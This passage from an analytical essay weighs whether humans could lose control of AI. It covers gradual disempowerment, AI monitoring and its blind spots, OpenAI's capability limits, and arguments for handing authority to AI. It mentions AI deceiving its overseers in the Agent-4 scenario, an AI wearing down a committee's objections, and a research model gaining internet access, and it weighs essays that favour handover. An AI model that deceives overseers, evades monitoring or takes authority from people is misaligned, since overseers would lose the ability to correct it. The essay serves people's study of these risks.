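That story assumes that developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend, so succeeding at alignment would prevent much of it. The best-known later version of the argument drops this assumption.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out that version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

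- Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly.
- They do so partly because people vote, boycott and complain, and partly because these systems can't run without people.
- AI that does the same work better or more cheaply would end this dependence, and would make votes and boycotts less effective too.
- Losses in one area would make it harder to correct losses in the others.
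- People could eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

Much depends on institutions needing people, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP and pay for labour around 60 percent. You can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because you earn money too. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer give people this buying power. Strikes would also lose their force, since employers could replace strikers with AI.

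States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need led governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. States that live on oil money need their citizens less. They can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil in 1969, but it was already a democracy then and still needs its people to work, so its example is only partly reassuring about a state that needs nobody.

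The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, an idea could spread even if it badly harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and later models were trained on the text. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so it is at most an early hint that culture could develop without humans.

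People might try to use one system to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This could work for a long time. But citizens who once funded the government would now depend on it for money, which would shift leverage from them to the government. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax, as tobacco companies did against regulation.

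Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, which is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, from absolute disempowerment, which is close to what he calls incapacitation. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, so many of them would probably not notice the loss.

Gradual disempowerment supports Premise 3, that people could not lastingly direct how AI uses its power, but it doesn't fully support Conclusion A. If companies and states keep automating because their rivals do, people could lose control of the future without any AI system gaining it.

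Institutions also sometimes look after people they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote, and governments in rich countries spend heavily on them. This shows that political rights can outlast economic usefulness, but it may not show that they would if everyone stopped being useful at once, because pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to grow old themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or a political crisis could interrupt it while people still had enough power to change course.

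### What happens to wages

In standard economic models, labour's share of income falls towards zero if machines can do everything people do. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models this by assuming that computers can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality may be supplementary. The economy eventually automates every bottleneck, because otherwise the fixed number of people would limit growth. It may leave some supplementary work to people.

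Once computers can do a job, nobody has a financial reason to pay a person more than the computers would cost. Restrepo therefore measures human work by the computing power needed to replace it, which puts a ceiling on labour's share:

labour's share ≤ human work ÷ (human work + computing power)

If the world's computers could do as much work as all its people, workers would get at most half of all income. If the computers could do 99 times as much, workers would get at most 1 percent. This maximum share keeps falling as long as computing power grows faster than the population.

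A smaller share doesn't have to mean lower wages, because the total could be far larger. Restrepo argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. A group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they did before, so an efficient market would employ them elsewhere only if their work there was worth at least as much. This argument applies to workers as a group, not to every worker, and it assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. It would fail if the zone needed land or energy that AI companies would pay more for, though Restrepo thinks AI would also help expand the supply of both.

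Economists who expect people to keep their jobs often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a person can write one contract or cook one meal, while a machine can write 100 contracts or cook 50 meals. The person's disadvantage is smaller in cooking, so she should cook. But if an hour of machine time costs $2, the machine can cook a meal for 4 cents, so nobody needs to pay her more than 4 cents for the one meal she cooks in an hour.

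She isn't necessarily poorer, because meals would be cheap too. If cooking were the only cost of a meal, her hour's wage would still buy one. But meals also need ingredients, fuel and a kitchen, and she would be bidding for these against machines that can produce far more with them. Comparative advantage therefore gives her useful work but doesn't guarantee a wage she can live on. It doesn't even reserve cooking for people, since an economy with enough machines would use them for both jobs, and competition from them would set the price of each.

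Wages might also rise for years before they fell, so rising pay would be weak evidence that people were going to stay important. In the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first make the remaining human jobs more valuable, but eventually they can take over enough of those jobs to push wages down. Kulveit and colleagues' paper includes a similar model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In that model, wages grow and then collapse before machines have taken the last task. In Restrepo's model, total wages rise smoothly if a shortage of computing power holds automation back. If the shortage is of good algorithms, wages in an occupation drop suddenly when a machine learns the last of that occupation's tasks.

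People might keep a large share of income if they wanted some things only from other people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild taste for live human musicians could, in theory, push labour's share towards 100 percent, but concludes that this probably won't happen. In theory, once everyone has plenty of cars and clothes, more of them are worth very little, so people might spend nearly all their money on concerts. But beachfront land will stay scarce too, and countries may keep buying weapons, however many they have, to have more than their rivals. Human entertainment also takes time, and most people would refuse a free ticket to a dull concert if they had something much better to do at home. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

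This suggests that most people would lose a source of influence they have had throughout history, which is that other people need their work. They would not necessarily be poor.

### Owning the machines

People might stop working and still keep control by owning the machines. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that wealth becomes more important when labour loses its value. If so, people start in a strong position, because they own almost everything. A few owners could end up in charge of everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control to AI.

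The AI researcher Beren Millidge disagreed in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He compared humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital and ran the government but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years, often peacefully. Most of the growth came from factories and railways, and it mostly benefited new firms whose founders often started with little. Landowners couldn't have bought a share of everything, because many of the best investments weren't open to outsiders or didn't yet exist. Millidge expects the same with AI because he thinks new kinds of wealth will appear in areas human investors understand poorly.

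Millidge also argued that small losses add up. If 1 percent of new wealth goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share keeps shrinking. At that rate, their share would halve after 69 rounds, which might take a very long time. He thinks newcomers actually gain much more than 1 percent, because incumbents probably capture less than half of the value in a growing economy today.

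Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. This is a fair point about wealth, but Millidge was mainly writing about power, and those heirs no longer run their countries. A better objection is that the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats could own property and enter politics. AI systems can do neither at present, so they would need a change in the law or human owners who let them do as they liked.

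A simple example helps to show how quickly ownership alone could shift. It builds on a model in Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), in which whoever reinvests more ends up with a growing share of the world's wealth. The numbers are invented. Suppose AI systems control 1 percent of all wealth and people own the other 99 percent. All wealth earns 10 percent a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people consume 4 percent of their wealth each year, so AI-controlled wealth grows by 10 percent and human wealth by 6 percent. The two are equal when

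99 × 1.06ᵗ = 1 × 1.10ᵗ

which gives t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.06), or about 124 years. By then people would be more than a thousand times as rich as when they started, so they might not feel they had lost anything. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates:

| Assumption | Years until AI systems control half of all wealth |
|---|---|
| Original example | 124 |
| People consume only 2 percent a year | 250 |
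| AI systems start with 10 percent of wealth | 59 |
| AI systems earn 20 percent a year, people still 10 percent | 37 |
| People also pass 5 percent of their wealth to AI control each year | 12 |

Thrift alone would therefore take over a century to shift half of all wealth, which leaves plenty of time to change the law. A faster shift would need another cause, such as fraud, political decisions to give AI systems property, much better investing by AI, or delegation. Better investing is plausible. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns from 1980 to 2010, apparently because they could afford better managers. But people could hire AI managers too, so AI systems would have this advantage only if they invested better for themselves than for their clients.

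Millidge also worries about delegation, which could happen without any change in legal ownership. Shareholders usually know much less about a company than its managers do, and mostly intervene to prevent the worst abuses. With AI managers this gap would be much larger, so people could lose practical control long before they lost their shares. One commenter replied that this problem would disappear if alignment were solved at a competitive cost, arguing that aristocrats would have kept their position if a matching share of industrialists and workers had been completely devoted to enriching them. That seems right about ownership, but the aristocrats would still have depended on courts and police to protect their property, and Millidge expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power.

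### Competition and the military

Owners could refuse to delegate, but Kulveit and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to rivals. Armies face the strongest pressure to delegate because losing is worst for them. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both have a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. If one side's drones pick targets in a second, an enemy unit that waits half a minute for an officer's approval may be destroyed before the approval comes.

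A government that automated its army, even if only because it feared a foreign rival, would need fewer soldiers and so have less reason to keep their families content. Machines that obey every order would also not refuse to put down a protest. Automation could therefore make a country safer from invasion while its citizens lost one of their oldest checks on their rulers. States would still find it hard to abstain. Christiano expected that some might really try to slow down, but that they would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

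Competition doesn't always lead countries to replace people with AI. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides gave up little by agreeing, because neither gains much by launching a few seconds sooner and a mistake could destroy them both. Countries will probably find it harder to make similar agreements about drones, cyberattacks and intelligence work, where speed helps every day and countries can survive mistakes.

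Delegation may also become hard to undo, and not only because people would depend on AI. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world in which people had handed over most tasks to 100 billion AI workers. AIs would by then be doing nearly everything, and they might not want people to take the work back.

### Would aligned AI warn people?

If AI systems did what people wanted, they would presumably warn people who were about to lose control. An aligned adviser could tell a minister that a new tax would make the government less dependent on voters, or tell voters which party planned to do something about it. It could also help rival companies and countries agree on limits and check that everyone kept to them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Their scenario therefore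 seems to require AI that is good enough to run civilisation but, oddly, of little help in preventing an outcome most of its users would hate.

A defender can reply that a warning is not enough when each party does better by ignoring it. Suppose two rival countries would both rather keep human officers than have both armies automated, but each would rather automate its own army whether or not the other does. Honest advisers would tell both countries to automate unless the two could agree on a treaty and verify it. An aligned AI also serves whoever it is aligned with, so a company's AI might warn the board about every threat to profits but have no reason to mention that voters were losing influence.

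The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, takes this reply very seriously. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that people could lose control even if AI faithfully followed its operators' goals, and gave a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That estimate seems too high based on this argument. The reply shows only that people could fail to coordinate, not that they probably will, and they would have better help than any earlier generation had.

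The objection is strongest against Christiano's picture of people who never fully realise what is happening. It is weaker if the people who profit from automation are not the ones who lose influence, because those who profit might understand the warning and ignore it. Good advice also helps people much more while they still have votes, savings and jobs to bargain with.

### Evidence so far

There is little direct evidence that AI is already displacing people. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. They think AI will be different because it could also do the kinds of new jobs that workers moved into after earlier waves of automation. This is plausible, but the historical record alone suggests that labour's share will hold steady.

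The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested how much influence ordinary citizens had by comparing what different groups wanted with what the American government did on 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002. When a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Citizens still often got what they wanted because they often agreed with the elites, so in Barry's terms they were lucky more than powerful. If Gilens and Page are right, voting protects people less than it appears to, and their protection depends a lot on elites continuing to need a prosperous public. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' account, though it suggests that AI would weaken a form of control that was never very strong.

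*Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, examined how chatbot use affects individuals. It used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were much more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. In some, the chatbot wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Conversations with these signs became more common over time, and users rated them higher than others.

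The ratings are probably the most important finding for gradual disempowerment, because a company that trains its chatbot to please customers could make the problem worse without meaning to. But the researchers measured the potential for harm from the text of conversations and mostly could not see what people did afterwards. They also studied only one company's chatbot. Even a perfect version of the study would be weak evidence about society as a whole. Employers, armies and governments could stop needing people even if everyone had healthy conversations with AI, and voters could remain in charge of a country where many people relied too much on a chatbot.

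## Human control over more capable machines

Competition might push people to give up control, but they might also work hard to keep it. Premise 3 implies that they would eventually fail, because less capable humans cannot indefinitely direct how a more capable party uses its power. There are many apparent counterexamples to this premise in ordinary life.

### How people direct experts

A homeowner who knows nothing about wiring can still direct an electrician. She tells him where she wants the sockets and can see afterwards whether they work. If she has doubts, she can pay another electrician to check the work. She can also dismiss the first one or sue him. Voters direct officials in a similar way. Few of them could set an interest rate, but they notice when prices double, and opposition parties are eager to tell them who is to blame.

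A homeowner who hires an electrician, like an investor who hires a fund manager, relies partly on other people who know about as much as the expert she hired, such as a second electrician or an expert witness in court. Nobody would know as much as a superhuman AI, so some of her safeguards would work less well against it.

People could still judge many results for themselves. Someone who knows no medicine can see that a patient has recovered, and a simple program can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. Results are harder to judge when they take decades to appear or look good at first, as with a badly wired socket that may work until it starts a fire.

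Other AI systems could still act as rivals by checking one system's work. This would help only if they were honest and didn't cooperate with it. People would also have to decide which system to believe when two disagreed. That is easier than finding the answer alone, but juries face the same task with expert witnesses and sometimes get it wrong.

The power to dismiss an AI depends on having a replacement. A government could replace one company's power grid system with another's, but it couldn't easily give up both if people no longer knew how to run the grid. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, worries about people handing decisions to machines in this way. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he describes agency as the capacity that lets us pursue everything else we value, and warns that people might lose it without any clear, dramatic moment.

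Law would probably lose more of its force than other means of control. An electrician obeys the law partly because the police are much stronger than he is, and partly because he could lose his savings and reputation. A court could fine an AI's owner or order the owner to shut the AI down, but this would work only while the owner still controlled it.

Software can far outperform people without disempowering them. A route planner finds better routes than most drivers, but it does nothing until someone asks, and the driver can ignore it. This suggests that very good tools would stop being tools when they choose their own next steps and act on them, as AI agents already do for hours at a time. They would then be more like an electrician, who also decides what to do next, than a route planner.

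People might stay in charge with the right help. The essay *What Success Might Look Like* describes a scenario in which a woman called Alice owns a company run by a superhuman AI. She can't follow the details of its work, but a copy of the AI, called Bob, looks after her and carries out her plans, so she remains meaningfully in control. The scenario is coherent and shows that control doesn't require understanding everything. But Alice depends heavily on the honesty of Bob, who is a copy of the system she is trying to direct.

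### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre argued that nobody will be in Alice's position. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he concluded that superintelligent AI would absorb power from people instead of granting it to them. He set five requirements for meaningful human control. A company's board meets them only partly in the case of its chief executive:

| Requirement | Rough meaning | Does a board have this over its chief executive? |
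|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensibility** | People can understand what the system is doing and why | Partly, through reports and audits |
| **Goal modification** | People can change its goals | Partly, through instructions and pay |
| **Behavioural boundaries** | People can set limits that it keeps to | Mostly, through contracts and law |
| **Decision override** | People can reverse a particular decision | Yes, if they hear of it in time |
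| **Emergency shutdown** | People can stop it altogether | Yes, by dismissal |

Few people would say that a board has no control, so these requirements are stricter than a test of Premise 3 needs. An AI could fail one or two of them without determining the future. They are still a useful checklist, partly because they depend on each other. For example, a board that doesn't understand a decision probably won't know to reverse it.

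Aguirre gave three arguments that people could not have this kind of control over superintelligent AI. One is that control is adversarial, because people would be trying to restrain something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He thinks any restraints they started with would fail. That is too strong as a general rule, because a big enough head start can outweigh skill. A good club player can beat the best chess engine if the engine starts without its queen and both rooks. But nobody would know in advance how big a head start people would need against a new kind of AI.

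A contest for control also requires the AI to have goals that its overseers don't share. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt defined "shutdown instructability", which roughly means that an AI shuts down when instructed to and doesn't inappropriately influence the person giving the instructions. They proved that such an AI would also preserve people's autonomy and avoid harming its user. It would not be an adversary, but developers would still need to work out how to build one and how to be sure they had succeeded. Aguirre's adversarial argument therefore loses most of its force if alignment succeeds.

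Aguirre thinks even a perfectly aligned AI would think so much faster and more deeply than humans that human control would be impossible or meaningless. At a thousand times human speed, an AI would do a week's work in the ten minutes its owner spent writing an instruction. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he imagines a chief executive whose AI carries out orders and also advises on what to order. The advice keeps proving good, and he asks when the human's role would shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

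This is a convincing case that people would lose oversight, but they could still keep control. If the AI does what people want, the outcome still changes when their wishes change, just as the homeowner decides which rooms have light without looking at a wire. Whether this counts as meaningful control depends on the definition. *Meaningful human control* describes an account with two conditions. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, which an aligned AI could do very well. "Tracing" requires that its decisions lead back to at least one person who properly understands the situation, which might often not be true of a superhuman AI. This would matter most if the AI's goals later changed, because nobody would understand its work well enough to notice.

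Aguirre's remaining argument is that developers are racing each other and companies feel pressure to delegate to AI, so even workable controls might go unused. There is more evidence for this argument than for his others. It gives reason to think people are more likely to lose control, but it is the least able to show that control is unattainable, because people can use laws and treaties to change the conditions under which they build AI.

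### Reviewing a million decisions a day

A hypothetical example illustrates the speed problem. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day for a bank, such as approving loans and refunds. A person who needs ten minutes to check each decision can check 48 in an eight-hour day. A hundred reviewers can check 4,800, or 0.48 percent of the total. Checking every decision would take about 21,000 reviewers, and ten times as many if the AI became ten times faster.

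The bank could check a random sample instead. If reviewers check a share *f* of decisions, have a probability *r* of recognising a bad one when they check it, and the AI makes *b* bad decisions that day, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f × r)ᵇ

| Bad decisions that day | Reviewers recognise all bad decisions they check | They recognise half | They recognise 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
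| 1,000 | 99 percent | 91 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 | 5 percent | 2 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 1 | 0.5 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.005 percent |

Sampling works well for common mistakes that people can recognise. If a thousand decisions a day were bad, reviewers would find about five of them, which is enough to notice a problem and look for its cause. Sampling works badly for rare disasters. If one decision a day were disastrous, perfect reviewers would catch one about every 208 days. The last column is the most relevant to superhuman AI, because a reviewer may examine a bad decision and see nothing wrong with it.

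Checking decisions one at a time also misses harm that many of them cause together. For example, each loan a bank makes might be sensible, even though together the loans would ruin the bank if house prices fell.

An AI assistant could read all million decisions. Suppose it flags 99 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.3 percent of the good ones. On a day with a thousand bad decisions, it would flag about 4,000 decisions, including 990 of the bad ones. The hundred reviewers could check every flagged decision before it took effect, and the rest could go ahead without delay. A disastrous decision would then have a 99 percent chance of reaching a person, up from about 0.5 percent.

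However, the bank would need to know that the 99 percent figure was right. People can test the assistant on mistakes they recognise, but those tests reveal little about mistakes they wouldn't notice. A second assistant might help. If each assistant misses 1 percent of bad decisions and their misses are independent, only one bad decision in 10,000 will get past both. But if they learned from the same data and miss the same kinds of mistakes, the second may add almost nothing. Assistants can restore coverage and much of the lost speed, but people still need some independent reason to trust them.

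Human control of each decision becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves, according to a research summary published by the Future of Life Institute. The summary proposed instead shaping an AI's behaviour by what a human operator would have done if involved. This could work well for decisions about refunds, where a person's judgement is a sensible standard. It would help less with a decision so complicated that the operator would have had no idea what to do.

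### How much people delegate now

AI companies are already delegating a lot of their own research to AI agents. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23 percent. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

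Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people are more involved there. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

Neither figure measures control directly. Someone who "steers" a code change might have designed it or only corrected one detail. When an agent finishes a task unaided, a person may still have chosen the task and checked the result. OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, so researchers have a practical reason to keep checking their work. That reason will weaken as the agents improve, even if the remaining mistakes are more serious.

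At present levels of capability, a company can still shut its AI systems down and will sometimes accept a loss to do so. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company described the pause as having "a real competitive cost".

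But OpenAI chose to pause for less than two weeks, and its rivals were free to continue. The computing power it freed went into other uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI has since reported that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An AI running at a thousand times human speed would do nearly ten hours' worth of thinking in that time. Someone would also have to realise that a halt was necessary.

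### Tools instead of agents

Aguirre proposes that developers build trustworthy tools without broad autonomy and avoid building the machines that would be hardest to control. A program can be far better than any biologist at predicting the shapes of proteins without being able to run a company. People would keep choosing the goals and could combine many such tools.

Keeping AI as a tool could preserve many of its benefits, especially in science. But customers want systems that finish whole jobs, and a general model can become an agent once someone gives it a goal and lets it act repeatedly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* for assuming that AI could remain a "mere tool" indefinitely, and said he didn't see how it could. His objection is strongest if companies are free to build whatever sells. A law against broadly autonomous systems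 would help, but governments would have to enforce it against companies and countries that expected to gain by breaking it.

### AI that monitors other AI

Boaz Barak, who had earlier doubted that AI would be much better than people at long-term strategy, wants to use AI to help keep people in charge. In *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, he worried that power could become concentrated in a few organisations or in AI itself. He called this a possible "default path", but not an inevitable one.

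In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Barak's later proposal, in which people would use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. People would not have to outthink every machine themselves, just as a government doesn't need a president who can outfight every criminal.

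Using aligned AI systems to oversee others would address the speed problem better than hiring more reviewers, and it could work even if some AI turned out misaligned. But people would need to know which systems were aligned before relying on them. They could use a second AI to check the first and a third to check the second, but eventually they would have to rely on a system they could check themselves or one they simply trusted.

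Barak himself doesn't think the present path leads there. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), also on Windows on Theory, he wrote that models had become more aligned as they became more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that AI safety researchers commonly expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If that view is right, the trend Barak found encouraging might not last.

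Mowshowitz praised Barak's post but concluded that "The Plan is No Plan". By his account, Barak's plan relies on gradual improvements to existing methods and a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or impose the cap. This criticism seems a little harsh, since a proposal can identify the right goal before anyone knows how to reach it. But the reliance on a cap does mean that aligned monitors may not be enough by themselves, because they also need time to get ahead.

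### Limits relative to people

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold.

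OpenAI's reasoning is close to Aguirre's argument about perfectly aligned AI. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* the company's warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a striking concession from a company trying to build such systems. OpenAI accepts something like Premise 3 when the gap in capability is large enough, and proposes to keep the gap smaller.

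Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it a week earlier as OpenAI's chief scientist. For each piece of text, a model gives a probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, so lower is better, and a model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would score 0.69. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the company's scores. The middle column below converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right piece, assuming natural logarithms:

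| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 percent | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40 percent | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47 percent | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent | Expected further "transformative capabilities" |

Small changes in the score can accompany very large changes in what a model can do, and nobody can reliably translate one into the other. Models can also become much more capable with almost no change in the score, which is at least as serious a problem. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering, so a limit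 set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into pieces. OpenAI calculates its scores on its own internal code, which rivals can't use as a test. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful and wants every leading developer to publish its scores, because the trend within one company's models is informative. But perplexity compares models only with each other, so it can't by itself show how far AI has surpassed people.

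OpenAI's test for the first threshold addresses this better because it would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model is doing, which bears directly on whether they can control it. The test might also be difficult to pass, since Pachocki thinks monitoring is getting harder as models get better at reasoning about their own reasoning.

The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to a company that didn't. They also did not mention governments, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published detailed proposals for legislation on the same day.

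Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, but a strict monitoring test could become a real limit if governments or rival companies adopted it. OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. For the same reason, a single leading developer that refused to join could make the rules much harder for the others to keep.

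## Handover: giving AI authority by choice

OpenAI's proposed limits assume that people should stay in charge. Some writers think people should eventually put AI in charge, once they have good reason to trust it, because it would govern better. In such a handover, people would deliberately give AI lasting authority over civilisation's direction. This differs from a takeover, in which AI acts against people's wishes, and from gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone deciding on it.

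Everyday delegation differs from handover because people keep the right to set the goals and to take the work back. A government that lets AI process tax returns has delegated, since parliament still sets the tax rates and could hire officials to do the work again. The government would be handing over authority if it also let the AI set the rates, gave up the power to overrule it, and did the same for defence, schools and everything else.

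A handover would make Conclusion A true even if people were able to keep control. Premise 3 is about whether people can direct a more capable party, but people who can might still decide to stop directing it.

### Trusting AI and letting it decide

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Kokotajlo distinguished two kinds of handover that could happen years apart. In a "trust-handoff", people let AI reach a position where it could plausibly take over if it tried, and so rely on it not to. In a "decision-handoff", AI makes the most important choices in practice, even if a person still signs off on them.

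He illustrated both with the "AI 2027" scenario. In September 2027, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 help secure the leading company's network, advise its executives and design their own successor. People still give the orders, but if Agent-4 has been deceiving them, they may already have lost. In a more hopeful version of the story, an obedient system called Safer-4 negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart in 2028. The committee overseeing it approves the treaty without objecting. Whenever members had objected before, the system patiently explained why they were wrong until they eventually agreed, so objecting had only delayed their approval.

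Kokotajlo thinks people could be right to trust an AI and still be wrong to let it make decisions. For example, a charity's chief executive might never lie and always obey the board, but have different values from the board and take bigger risks than it would like. He expects powerful people to trust AIs too early, while the danger is still high, and to wait too long to let them make decisions, keeping a "human in the loop" who mostly slows things down.

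A commenter found the idea of handing over trust hard to define. A company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, but nobody would say that the shareholders had handed over trust to them. The commenter also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing over trust. Kokotajlo admitted he was somewhat dissatisfied with his terms and asked for alternatives. The second objection seems more important, because people can hardly consent to a step they don't notice taking.

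### The case for handing over

Scott Alexander defended handover in *Against Against Handover*, an essay from October 2026. He described five versions, ranging from a limited guardian to a godlike ruler. A limited guardian might do no more than stop people from building biological weapons. The course of civilisation would still depend almost entirely on what people wanted, so this version barely counts as AI determining the future. In the fifth version, titled "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) says she thinks Alexander favours this version, though she isn't certain.

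Alexander also argued that the state is a service provider, which people may automate like any other. This is persuasive for the parts of government that resemble a business, such as issuing passports or repairing roads. But customers tell a supplier what they want and switch to another if they dislike the result. If voters could likewise instruct and replace an automated state, they would only have delegated work to it. The argument therefore supports automating much of the civil service, but not the fifth version, in which AI also decides what the state is for.

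*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes a fuller case. It argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. AI could also be much better at hard decisions, such as how to divide the resources of space, and fast enough to make them during very rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI that keeps thinking about moral arguments and sometimes changes its mind, because AI that only enforced today's values might preserve any mistakes in them.

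The essay sets demanding conditions for handing over most decisions to AI. People should first have strong evidence that the AI has no hidden schemes. The AI should also be better at philosophy than the best humans, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and have already made good decisions when less was at stake, for instance in running a company. People should then make the biggest decisions in consultation with AI for a period. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current systems are not coherent enough, but suspects that Claude would already make better decisions than most presidents.

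The essay tries to make handover sound less strange by comparing it to representative democracy, in which voters give power to politicians. But voters can remove disappointing politicians at the next election, so an elected government is closer to the fund manager an investor can dismiss. Bentham's Bulldog's other comparison, with children who gradually take over from their parents' generation, is better in this respect, because parents can't take power back once they are dead. But the children are human, so humanity keeps its influence when they take over.

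Much of the essay's urgency comes from its guesses about how valuable different futures would be. Bentham's Bulldog thinks human control would probably produce a world that nobody steers towards what is morally best. He guesses that such a world has less than 10 percent of the value of one run on a compromise between reasonable moral views, and that the compromise world has less than 10 percent of the value of the best possible world. If so, human control would achieve less than 1 percent of the possible value, and a handover with a 1-in-50 chance of producing the best world would be worth more, unless a failed handover was much worse than a world with no value. Few people would accept those odds, which suggests that most people don't share the guesses or don't judge the future only by its total value.

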